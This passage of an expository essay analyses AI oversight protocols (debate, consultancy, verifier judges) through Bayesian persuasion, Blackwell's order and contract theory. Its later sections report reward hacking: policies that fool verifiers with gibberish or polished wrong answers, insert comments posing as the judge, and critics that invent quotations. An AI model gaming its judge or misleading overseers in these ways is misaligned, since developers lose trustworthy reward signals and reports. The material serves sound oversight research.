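Each speaker may also know only part of the truth. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) models two sellers, who each know the quality of only their own product, and a buyer, who can buy one product or neither. If the buyer makes the best choice given the evidence, honest reporting is an equilibrium only under certain conditions on the prior. But if the buyer commits in advance to a decision rule, which may be randomized, some rule always makes honesty an equilibrium and gives the buyer the highest possible payoff. Developers are well placed to make such commitments because they can write the rule that turns verdicts into rewards.

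**Opposed interests** are easier to arrange, at least in principle, by rewarding one debater when the judge accepts the answer and the other when the judge rejects it. But trained models may also have aims that their rewards don't describe, and some protocols called debate let the critic agree with the answer.

The least certain assumption is that the speakers play an equilibrium. Training may not find one, or may find an uninformative one when there are several. Gentzkow and Kamenica also note that speakers who take turns may stay quiet even when they would like to reveal something, because revealing it could provoke others into revealing more.

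The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right only 88% of the time, even with opposed debaters, so at least one assumption must have failed, perhaps including the one that the judge is an ideal Bayesian.

### What if the judge cannot check what the speakers say?

So far the judge could trust the evidence, even if not the speaker's reasons for choosing it. In the opposite case, which economists call *cheap talk*, a speaker can say anything without penalty, whether or not it is true. A consultant who always wants the judge to accept the function will then say whatever is most persuasive, whether the function is correct or wrong, so an ideal judge learns nothing.

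Adding an opponent doesn't help if the judge has no evidence beyond what the two speakers say. The consultant tries to raise the chance of acceptance and the opponent tries to lower it. Each speaker has the same statements available, with the same effects on the judge, whether the function is correct or wrong, so the two play the same zero-sum game in both cases. By the minimax theorem, a finite zero-sum game has only one value, which here is the chance of acceptance when both sides play optimally. The judge therefore accepts correct and wrong functions at the same rate, and the verdict carries no information about correctness, however many turns the debate has.

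Cheap talk can be informative when the speakers care about more than winning. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Battaglini that two speakers can usually reveal everything in some equilibrium if the unknown state has several dimensions. But that result doesn't extend to debaters who care only about the verdict, because the minimax argument applies for any number of dimensions.

In *verifiable disclosure*, by contrast, speakers may withhold evidence but can't fake it, so what they can show depends on the truth. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of Milgrom and Roberts (1986), full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in each state, some speaker wants the judge to know that state. Opposed debaters meet this condition because the consultant wants the judge to know when a function is correct, and the opponent when it is wrong.

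Whether the judge needs an opponent depends on what the speakers can prove. If a consultant can prove that correct functions are correct, the judge can reject any function that comes without a proof, and one speaker is enough. But programmers can often prove that a function is wrong by showing one failing input, while proving that it is correct may be impractical. A consultant who wants the function accepted will never show the failing input, so the judge needs an opponent who will. Debate's advantage over consultancy should be greatest where mistakes are easy to prove and correctness is hard to prove.

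Most real debates fall between these two cases. A judge may be able to check a quotation but not a debater's claim about what it implies. To hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is to assume that debate is not cheap talk, because false statements leave the speaker open to a reply that true ones don't.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a single speaker does at least as well under full commitment as under any other form of communication with the same judge. So in the code example, no consultant can use any form of communication, including cheap talk and selective disclosure, to get an ideal judge to accept more than 60% of functions. A judge who accepts more than that is not reasoning as the theory assumes.

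### When more information makes a player worse off

For a single ideal judge, extra information from a fixed source never hurts. When several people act on the same information, it can.

*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives the example of two banks that have to raise money either today or tomorrow. Conditions will be good on one day and bad on the other. If both banks choose the good day, each earns $10 million. If only one does, it earns $25 million and the other loses $1 million. Suppose Bank 1 knows which day is good and Bank 2 has no idea. Bank 1 picks the good day and Bank 2 picks at random, so on average Bank 1 earns $17.5 million and Bank 2 earns $4.5 million.

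If someone then announces which day is good, both banks choose it and earn $10 million each. Bank 1 already knew which day was good, but it earns $7.5 million less than before because its rival now knows too. The banks' combined profit falls from $22 million to $20 million.

A panel of judges with different priorities can have a similar problem. Ravindran and Cui describe an election with two equally likely states and three voters. The first voter slightly prefers candidate 1 in one state and strongly prefers candidate 2 in the other. The second has the same preferences with the states swapped, and the third always prefers candidate 1. If nobody knows the state, the first two voters elect candidate 2. If everyone knows it, one of them always joins the third voter, so candidate 1 wins in both states and the first two voters are worse off on average. Opposed candidates still reveal the state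 in every equilibrium, so competition between them hurts most of this panel, even though it helps a single judge.

Blackwell's order therefore has no single equivalent for games, but Lagziel and colleagues describe several partial ones. Peski (2008) worked out when one information structure is better than another for a given player in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya studied games in which all players have the same interests, and found that variants of garbling determine when two information structures lead to the same outcomes. Bergemann and Morris (2016) extended garbling to games with any number of players.

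Lagziel and colleagues compare public sources of information, which they call oracles, while keeping each player's private information fixed. One oracle dominates another if, in every game and for any signals the other uses, it can produce exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. This order ranks oracles by the outcomes they can produce, but doesn't show who benefits from those outcomes.

An oracle that can't randomise its signals may dominate another even if it can't distinguish every pair of states the other can, because the players' private information may distinguish those states instead. The conditions are stricter if oracles can randomise. They then depend on how the players' information divides the possible states into groups. Everyone always knows which group contains the true state, and knows that everyone else knows it. If there is only one group, an oracle dominates another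 exactly when it can distinguish every pair of states the other can. Lagziel and colleagues also give a full answer for two groups, but the general problem with more than two is still open.

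## What if the judge does not reason like an ideal Bayesian?

A judge with unlimited time to think can still draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Suppose 30% of the functions a model writes are correct, and a critic accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Without the critic, the judge rejects every function and is right 70% of the time.

When the critic accepts a function, an ideal Bayesian raises the probability that it is correct from 30% to

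0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 39%.

This is still below 50%, so the Bayesian goes on rejecting everything and is still right 70% of the time.

Now take a judge who forgets, once the critic has spoken, that most of the functions are wrong. Acceptance is 1.5 times as likely for a correct function as for a wrong one, so this judge concludes that an accepted function is 60% likely to be correct, and follows the critic. Out of 100 functions, the judge rightly accepts 18 and rightly rejects 42, so it is right only 60% of the time. Having a critic is at least as good as having none in Blackwell's order, but it has made this judge less accurate. (A judge who repeats the critic's verdict without checking it would make the same mistakes.)

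Ignoring the base rate does less harm when the evidence is strong. If the critic had protocol A's acceptance rates of 90% and 30%, an acceptance would raise the probability to 56%. Both judges would then follow the critic and be right 76% of the time.

A judge who applied Bayes' rule perfectly but started from the wrong prior, believing that half of the functions were correct, would also follow the weaker critic. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that the guarantees of Bayesian reasoning depend on using the same prior that generated the cases.

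Although the forgetful judge is right less often with the critic, its verdict is more informative. Without the critic, the judge always rejects, so its verdict gives no information about any particular function. With the critic, it accepts 60% of correct functions and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose a developer gains 1 from accepting a correct function and loses 0.5 from accepting a wrong one. Following the judge then earns 0.04 per function on average, while rejecting everything earns 0 and accepting everything loses 0.05. The judge's poor reasoning harms the developer only if the developer takes the verdict at face value.

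### Which judges never lose from better evidence?

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) identifies which ways of forming beliefs, called updating rules, respect Blackwell's order. An updating rule is *Blackwell monotone* if replacing an experiment with one that dominates it never lowers the user's expected payoff in any decision. It is *strictly* Blackwell monotone if, in addition, a strictly better experiment always raises the payoff in at least one decision. The user takes the action that looks best given their belief, which may be wrong, and Whitmeyer calculates the average payoff using the true probabilities.

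The main theorem covers rules that *systematically distort beliefs*. For such a rule there is a function φ, the same for every experiment, with

judge's belief = φ(Bayesian belief).

A judge who rounds every belief to the nearest 10% has a rule of this kind. So does a judge who always ignores a base rate of 30%, because this turns a Bayesian belief of 39% into 60%, and one of 22% into 40%. A judge who trusts long transcripts more than short ones has no such rule, because the distortion depends on the transcript's length as well as the belief it supports.

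Within this class, Bayes' rule is the only strictly monotone rule. If we ask only that better evidence never hurts, and that φ has no sudden jumps, the answer depends on the number of states:

| Number of states | Rules under which better evidence never hurts |
|---|---|
| Two | Bayes' rule, and *extreme-belief aversion* |
| Three or more | Bayes' rule, and holding one fixed belief whatever the evidence |

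A judge with extreme-belief aversion reasons correctly but never assigns a probability below some lower limit or above some upper one, say 10% and 90%. Evidence that would move a Bayesian from 95% to 99% neither helps nor harms this judge.

The proof explains why a third state matters. If the rule replaces a Bayesian belief *x* with a different belief *y*, Whitmeyer shows that it must also replace every belief close to *x* with *y*, since otherwise a slight change in the evidence could cause a sudden drop in the payoff of some decision. The beliefs replaced with *y* therefore form a region, which can end only at *y* itself, where the judge is right. With two states, the possible beliefs form a line, which a single point can divide. With three states, they fill a triangle, which a single point can't divide, so the region has to cover all of it and the judge believes *y* whatever the evidence.

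A pairwise comparison has three or four states, so a judge who merely avoids extreme beliefs is no longer safe there.

Two of Whitmeyer's examples, retold here with functions, show how overreaction and underreaction cause harm. Suppose half of the functions are correct. Merging a correct one gains 20 and merging a wrong one loses 30, so a user should merge a function only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct.

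Suppose failing a test suite proves a function wrong, while passing raises the probability that it is correct to only 56%. A Bayesian merges nothing and earns 0. A judge who overreacts to a pass and puts the probability at 62.5% merges every function that passes and loses about 1.9 on each. With higher stakes, the loss from overreacting can be as large as we like.

A judge who underreacts might move only halfway from the prior of 50% to the Bayesian belief. Compare two critics, one of which gives a more detailed report:

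| Critic | Report | How often | Bayesian belief | Judge's belief | Judge merges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Faulty | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Brief | Fine | 2/3 | 75% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Detailed | Faulty | 1/3 | 0% | 25% | No |
| Detailed | Probably fine | 1/3 | 62.5% | 56% | No |
| Detailed | Almost certainly fine | 1/3 | 87.5% | 69% | Yes |

The detailed critic dominates the brief one, because merging its two favourable reports gives the brief critic's "fine". A Bayesian judge earns 5 per function on average with either critic. The judge that underreacts earns 5 with the brief critic but only about 4.6 with the detailed one, because it rejects functions reported as "probably fine".

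Even so, this judge does better with either critic than with none. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that a judge who underreacts never does worse with some evidence than with none. Evidence can hurt such a judge when it adds to what the judge already has, as a critic's evidence does when the judge has already read the code.

A developer may care about only one decision, such as whether to merge at fixed stakes. The judge's beliefs can then be badly wrong without doing damage, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a judge who says 99% instead of 80% makes the same decision. But Whitmeyer shows that for a single decision, leaving aside beliefs of exactly 0% or 100%, better evidence is always safe only for a judge who accepts and rejects just as a Bayesian would, or who makes the same choice every time.

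Some rules outside the class of systematic distortions can also work. Whitmeyer constructs a strictly monotone rule in which the judge avoids extreme beliefs, but less so when the experiment as a whole is more informative. The theorem shows that under any other systematic distortion, better evidence hurts for some pair of experiments and some decision. It doesn't establish how often this happens, and such cases may be rare in practice.

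### When can a developer correct for a bad judge?

Random errors that vary from case to case are *noise*. If a judge flips a quarter of its verdicts at random, nobody can tell which ones it flipped, so the lost information can't be recovered. Errors that follow a pattern are *bias*, and a developer who knows the pattern can reverse it. A judge known to be wrong every time is perfectly informative, like the earlier rain forecaster whose forecasts were always on the wrong side of 50%.

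A judge with an unknown bias can be as uninformative as pure noise. Suppose a judge is either always right or always wrong, and the developer thinks both are equally likely. For the developer, the judge then has a 50% chance of accepting a function, whether or not the function works. This gives the judge the same table as a coin toss, so a single verdict carries no information about whether the function works.

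The difference appears as soon as the developer has a labelled case, meaning a function already known to be correct or wrong. If the judge gets one such function right, all its other verdicts are reliable, and if it gets it wrong, they are all reliable once reversed. A coin toss stays useless however many labelled cases there are. To represent this difference, we have to make the judge's bias part of the state:

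| State of the function | Judge is always right | Judge is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wrong | Rejects | Accepts |

There are now four states instead of two. A verdict shows which diagonal of the table the true state is on, and a labelled case shows which column it is in. Together they show whether the function works, but neither is enough alone. With the larger table, one protocol dominates another less often.

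Most judges have both noise and bias. Suppose a judge is right either 80% or 20% of the time, again with equal chances. If it gets three labelled cases right, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is the 80% judge, and its next verdict has a 79% chance of being right. Further labelled cases can raise that chance to at most 80%, because the remaining error is noise.

Labelled cases also help only with patterns that the developer looks for. Suppose a judge is always right about short functions and always wrong about long ones, and the two are equally common. If the developer pools all the labelled cases, the judge will look no better than a coin toss. Sorting the cases by length would show the developer that reversing the judge's verdicts on long functions gives the right answer every time.

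### What does recalibration change?

If a judge reports probabilities, the developer can use labelled cases to replace each one with how often such answers turn out to be correct. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) does this with a curve that has two adjustable numbers:

log odds of the truth = α × log odds of the judgement + β.

A perfectly calibrated judge has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is below 1, the judge's probabilities are too extreme, and if β is not zero, they lean towards one answer.

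In the experiment, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. At first α was about 0.29, so when people said 90%, the true probability was about 65% (ignoring β, which was small). The novices then practised with an AI model that was 94% accurate. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

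In a final test without the AI, calibration improved only among people who had seen the cautious probabilities. Their α rose to about 0.55, so a stated 90% now corresponded to an actual probability of about 77%.

Better calibration does not necessarily make judgements more informative. If people learn to pull all their probabilities towards 50% by the same rule, recalibration undoes the change, and the old and new judgements are equally informative. To check for this, the researchers recalibrated the judgements from before and after the practice and tested whether the later ones were a mean-preserving spread of the earlier ones. They compared the area under each cumulative distribution, which is the integral *S*(*t*) from the formula for the informativeness gap.

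The later judgements were more informative, but only barely, and the gain looked about the same in all three groups. People who saw the cautious probabilities had apparently learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells called for less certainty. (The researchers made this comparison by eye from a graph, and had not planned it in advance.)

If a developer will recalibrate judges' stated probabilities anyway, training the judges to state their confidence more accurately may add very little. This training matters much more if people will take the stated probabilities at face value.

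Recalibration is difficult in practice because it needs labels. According to the study, measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements. The labelled cases also have to resemble the ones the judge will face later, but developers most need oversight on problems whose answers they can't label. A recalibration curve fitted to easy functions could mislead developers if the judge's bias is different on hard ones.

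### What have real judges done that a Bayesian could not?

Even an ideal Bayesian is sometimes unlucky, so a few wrong verdicts don't show that a judge isn't one. But if an ideal Bayesian's prior matches the questions, seeing more evidence can't make it less accurate on average, since it could always keep its first answer. Its average confidence in its answers must also equal the expected share that are right.

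A further test is whether the judge's belief in the true answer rises on average as evidence arrives. A Bayesian's belief does, even if its prior is wrong, as long as it knows how likely each piece of evidence is under each answer. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) says that Bayesian inference "does not lead one astray on average". On a two-choice question, this means that belief in the false answer falls on average.

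Carro and colleagues provide data for the first two tests. Their experiments involved 507 people, 92 of whom answered a question before and after reading a debate about it, while another 80 did the same with a consultant. Here are those results alongside some of the model judges':

| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
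| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a result a Bayesian could produce. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it.

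The change in confidence is much harder to explain. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though their accuracy didn't improve. If we read the ratings as probabilities, people were overconfident by 6 points before the consultancy and 25 points after it. The 25-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the accuracy figure. With debate, the gap shrank from 17 points to 10. The ratings aren't exactly probabilities, because the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident. But if 0 meant a guess between two answers, a rating of 73 would mean an even higher probability, and the overconfidence would be worse.

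These ratings still contain information that a developer could recover by recalibrating. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who judged alone after a debate with those who went on to discuss it in groups. Overall, 61% of the answers given straight after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85.

Gemma-3-4b, the small open model in the last row, failed most clearly. Its accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points to near chance, when it could have kept its first answers. Carro and colleagues tested eight models, but a fall this large is still very unlikely to be random variation. Claude Sonnet 4's two losses are less certain because both are near the usual cutoff for significance and the study made many comparisons.

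In another experiment, the researchers formed panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and prompted each judge to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Reading the debate raised accuracy from 91% to 97% among judges with a true belief and lowered it from 11% to 4% among those with a false one. The judges seem to have interpreted the evidence to fit their beliefs, but they may simply have been following instructions, because the prompt also told them to answer from their assigned point of view.

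Adding more copies didn't help. Majority votes were right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, and in half of these panels most judges had the false belief.

The style of an argument can bias human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate and found that style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

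### Why did research make people trust wrong answers?

*Confirmation bias* describes an experiment that bears on the test of belief in false answers. In it, 106 people each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

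People ended up right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it (*p* = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people could have matched these figures by accepting its answers without doing any research. In a preliminary experiment, people who could chat with an older model before answering were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%, *p* = 0.003). An ideal Bayesian who knew how reliable the model was would have done at least as well as the model, because they could have copied its answers.

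After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a judge starts out 75% sure that the model is right, and that a search exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the search finds nothing, a Bayesian becomes 83% sure. A Bayesian's confidence would therefore rise for the 60% of wrong answers that the search misses and fall to zero for the other 40%, which lowers the average for wrong answers from 75% to 50%. The study measured confidence in log odds, and a Bayesian's log odds for wrong answers should also fall on average.

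A judge who overestimates the search can get the opposite result. Suppose the judge applies Bayes' rule correctly but thinks that a search would expose 80% of wrong answers, when it exposes only 10%. Finding nothing then raises the judge's confidence to 94%, and the judge's average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75% to 84%.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 suggested for its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A long, careful search could therefore still have little chance of finding the mistake. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so a few unusually misleading ones could account for some of the rise in confidence.

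## Does a ranking hold once a model is trained against the judge?

Blackwell's theorem assumes fixed signal probabilities, but training a policy on a judge's verdicts changes them, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when this raises the reward without improving the work.

### How training can reverse a ranking

Suppose a policy solves some mathematics problems and fails on others. When it fails, it can write either an ordinary wrong answer or a polished one, with confident wording and no visible gaps. In the plain protocol, the judge reads only the answer, and in debate it also hears objections. The acceptance rates are invented:

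| Protocol | Correct answer | Ordinary wrong answer | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| Debate | 80% | 30% | 30% |

Before training, all the wrong answers are ordinary. The plain verdict has rates of 90% and 30%, and debate has rates of 80% and 30%, so the plain verdict dominates.

The developer now trains one copy of the policy with each protocol. Under the plain protocol, a polished wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and an ordinary one gets 0.3, so the policy learns to polish its wrong answers. Under debate, both get 0.3, so polishing doesn't increase the reward. After training, the plain judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, while debate still accepts 80% and 30%. Debate now dominates the plain protocol, because an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.7 (against 1.1 for the plain verdict), and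 a rejection divides them by 3.5 (against 2).

The plain protocol also gives the policy a weaker incentive to solve problems. A correct answer used to earn 0.6 more reward than a wrong one, and now earns only 0.1 more.

This is consistent with Blackwell, because neither protocol dominates the other if we treat the three kinds of answer as three states. The original ranking held only because one kind of wrong answer never came up. A protocol that dominated for every kind of answer the policy might write would still dominate for any mix of them. But a developer can't list all those kinds in advance, and a test set drawn from the untrained policy may not include the ones that training will produce.

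### When a better verifier gives worse training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each final answer with the reference, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program rejected, since some were correct but in an unusual format. They tested the small model both in its original form and after fine-tuning it for verification.

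In a test on answers that the program had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers accepted from 49% to 62%. The share of acceptances that were right also rose, from 68% to 73%. About 17% of these answers were correct, which implies that both versions accepted roughly 5% of the wrong ones. On these averages over four datasets, the fine-tuned verifier dominates. (On the dataset used for the main training runs it falls just short, because its acceptances were right 69% of the time and the original's 70%.)

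But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the one trained with the original. Its best average score on six benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for training with the original verifier and 55.0% for training with the program alone. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long strings of gibberish.

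The original verifier had the same weakness. In a separate test, answers made of empty symbols fooled it 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original verifier, so a stronger policy might have done so. A third verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted nearly all such attacks, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training.

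Large differences between judges may survive training better than small ones. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with judges that had no reference answers. At the start, each judge's cutoff was set at the point where it accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the false acceptance rates for the smaller of the two policies:

| Judge | Before training | Steps 101–150 |
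|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.1% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.5% | 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 26.8% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43.0% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 91% |

The best judge before training was still the best afterward, and the three with initial error rates between 26% and 29% stayed ahead of the three that started above 40%. But within each group of three, the judge that ranked last before training ranked first after it. These figures cover only one kind of error, so they can't show that one judge dominates another after training.

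Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary-looking solutions. One added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than four percentage points at any stage of training. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

Researchers can see this only because they have the right answers. Where there are none, they may use a stronger model as the standard, but a policy can learn to fool that model too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained with judges that reason before they decide. These policies learned to produce adversarial outputs that scored well both with the stronger judge used as the standard and on a widely used benchmark.

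### Does debate protect the judge?

In the invented example, debate's error rates stayed the same during training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether real debate has this advantage. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself, and the policy solved slightly fewer at the start of training.

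The same policy wrote solutions as "Alice" and criticised them as "Bob". Alice's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's votes that went to Alice, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The baseline had no Bob, and the judge read only the solution. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer, as a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If *t* and *f* are the true and false acceptance rates, *c* is the share of answers that are correct, and *a* is the share that the judge accepts, then

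MCC = (*t* − *f*) × √( *c*(1 − *c*) / (*a*(1 − *a*)) ).

With half the answers correct, the plain judge in the invented example falls from 0.61 to 0.14, while debate stays at 0.50.

In the baseline, reward also kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

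| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the reference answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without labels, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak is risky even if the peak is high.

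The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with reference answers. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so slower learning could explain part of the delay in hacking. A higher MCC, like any single score, doesn't show that debate came to dominate the baseline.

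The baseline went wrong when Alice began adding comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. This behaviour did not appear with debate, although Alice still took shortcuts.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, hacking began sooner. A critique slowed the judge's decline, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage, much as in most of the comparisons without training.

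Showing the judge more did not always help. In a preliminary test, the judge saw two solutions and rewarded the one it judged better. Seeing a second solution can't make an ideal judge worse at assessing the first, but the policy hacked this judge faster than in the baseline. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and that comparisons efficiently trained the policy towards those preferences.

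### Why limiting the critic helped

In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found persuasive whether or not they were sound. Bob soon won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all three worked.

Cutting words from a finished critique is a garbling, so it could never help an ideal judge. The length limit helped here because the judge gave too much weight to length, and because the limit changed what Bob learned to write. If Bob could always persuade the judge to reject, every solution would earn zero, so the verdict would carry no information and the policy could learn nothing from it.

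The 150-word limit is also too short for explaining some errors, and it did not make Bob honest. The usual prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured rejection, and late in training Bob rarely confirmed them. With the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions.

Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept some dishonesty from Bob, the critic, because they use only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Critiques therefore only have to lead to rewards that improve Alice's answers, but a misleading critique can still cause the judge to reject good work. They also ran an experiment in which they trained Bob with the true labels. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore have information that doesn't affect the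 judge's verdict.

Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. The policy's solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Such objections make the judge reject correct solutions, which lowers the true acceptance rate, whereas a policy that hacks the judge with polished mistakes raises the false acceptance rate. Debate can therefore reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

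Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The policy in the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and the judge could assess the solutions well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the policy's parameters. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments differed in all these ways at once. Since Bob also hacked the judge until the word limits were added, the rules of the debate may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

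It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the policy. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics gave results no better than the baseline. They cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many samples and found that critiques helped but optimising the critic added little.

Earlier work can't settle these questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but those debaters defended assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Training could change how they argued, but not which answers the judge had to assess.

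### What should a reward reveal?

So far the state has been whether an answer is correct. In training, a developer may also care how the policy reached the answer. Economists study a similar situation in principal–agent theory, where a principal pays an agent whose action is hidden, and the state is that action.

Suppose a policy can either derive an answer or guess it by extending a pattern from a few small cases. On the training problems, derivations are right 80% of the time and guesses 75%, but guesses are often wrong on other problems. One protocol checks only the final answer and always judges it correctly. Another checks only the steps, and accepts 90% of derivations and 20% of guesses, whether or not the answer is right.

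If the policy uses both methods equally often, the step check accepts 56% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, so it is nearly useless for judging correctness, which the answer check judges perfectly. But the answer check rewards a derivation only 0.05 more than a guess, while the step check rewards it 0.70 more. The answer check therefore dominates when the state is correctness, but the ranking reverses when the state is the policy's method. If derivations also lose 0.1 for their length, the answer check will train the policy to guess.

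The two rankings agree if the policy's method affects the verdicts only through correctness, because any noise that turns one protocol's verdicts into the other's then does so whichever state we care about. The step check usefully breaks this condition because its verdicts depend directly on the method. Polished mistakes also break it, but they do harm by letting the policy change its chance of acceptance without changing whether it is right.

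Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) shows that an extra signal is worth using in a contract exactly when it adds information about the agent's action to what the principal already observes. Even a very noisy signal can meet this condition, known as the *informativeness principle*.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives a version with two levels of effort, high (*H*) and low (*L*). If the agent is averse to risk and the principal wants high effort, the best payment *s*(*x*) after outcome *x* satisfies

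1 / *u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × (1 − *f*_L(*x*) / *f*_H(*x*)).

Here *f*_H(*x*) and *f*_L(*x*) are the probabilities of *x* under high and low effort, *u*′ is the value of a little more money to the agent, and λ and μ are positive constants. The payment rises with the ratio *f*_H/*f*_L, so the agent earns more for outcomes that are more likely under high effort relative to low effort. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal can already predict the agent's effort from the contract and doesn't need to infer it from the outcome.

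We can calculate the same ratios for a developer who uses both the answer check and the step check:

| Result | Probability with a derivation | Probability with a guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, steps pass | 72% | 15% | 4.8 |
| Wrong answer, steps pass | 18% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Right answer, steps fail | 8% | 60% | 0.13 |
| Wrong answer, steps fail | 2% | 20% | 0.10 |

To encourage derivations, the developer should give a higher reward for a wrong answer with sound steps than for a right answer without sound steps. If derivations and guesses were equally likely to pass the step check, the reward should ignore the check's result because it would not help distinguish them.

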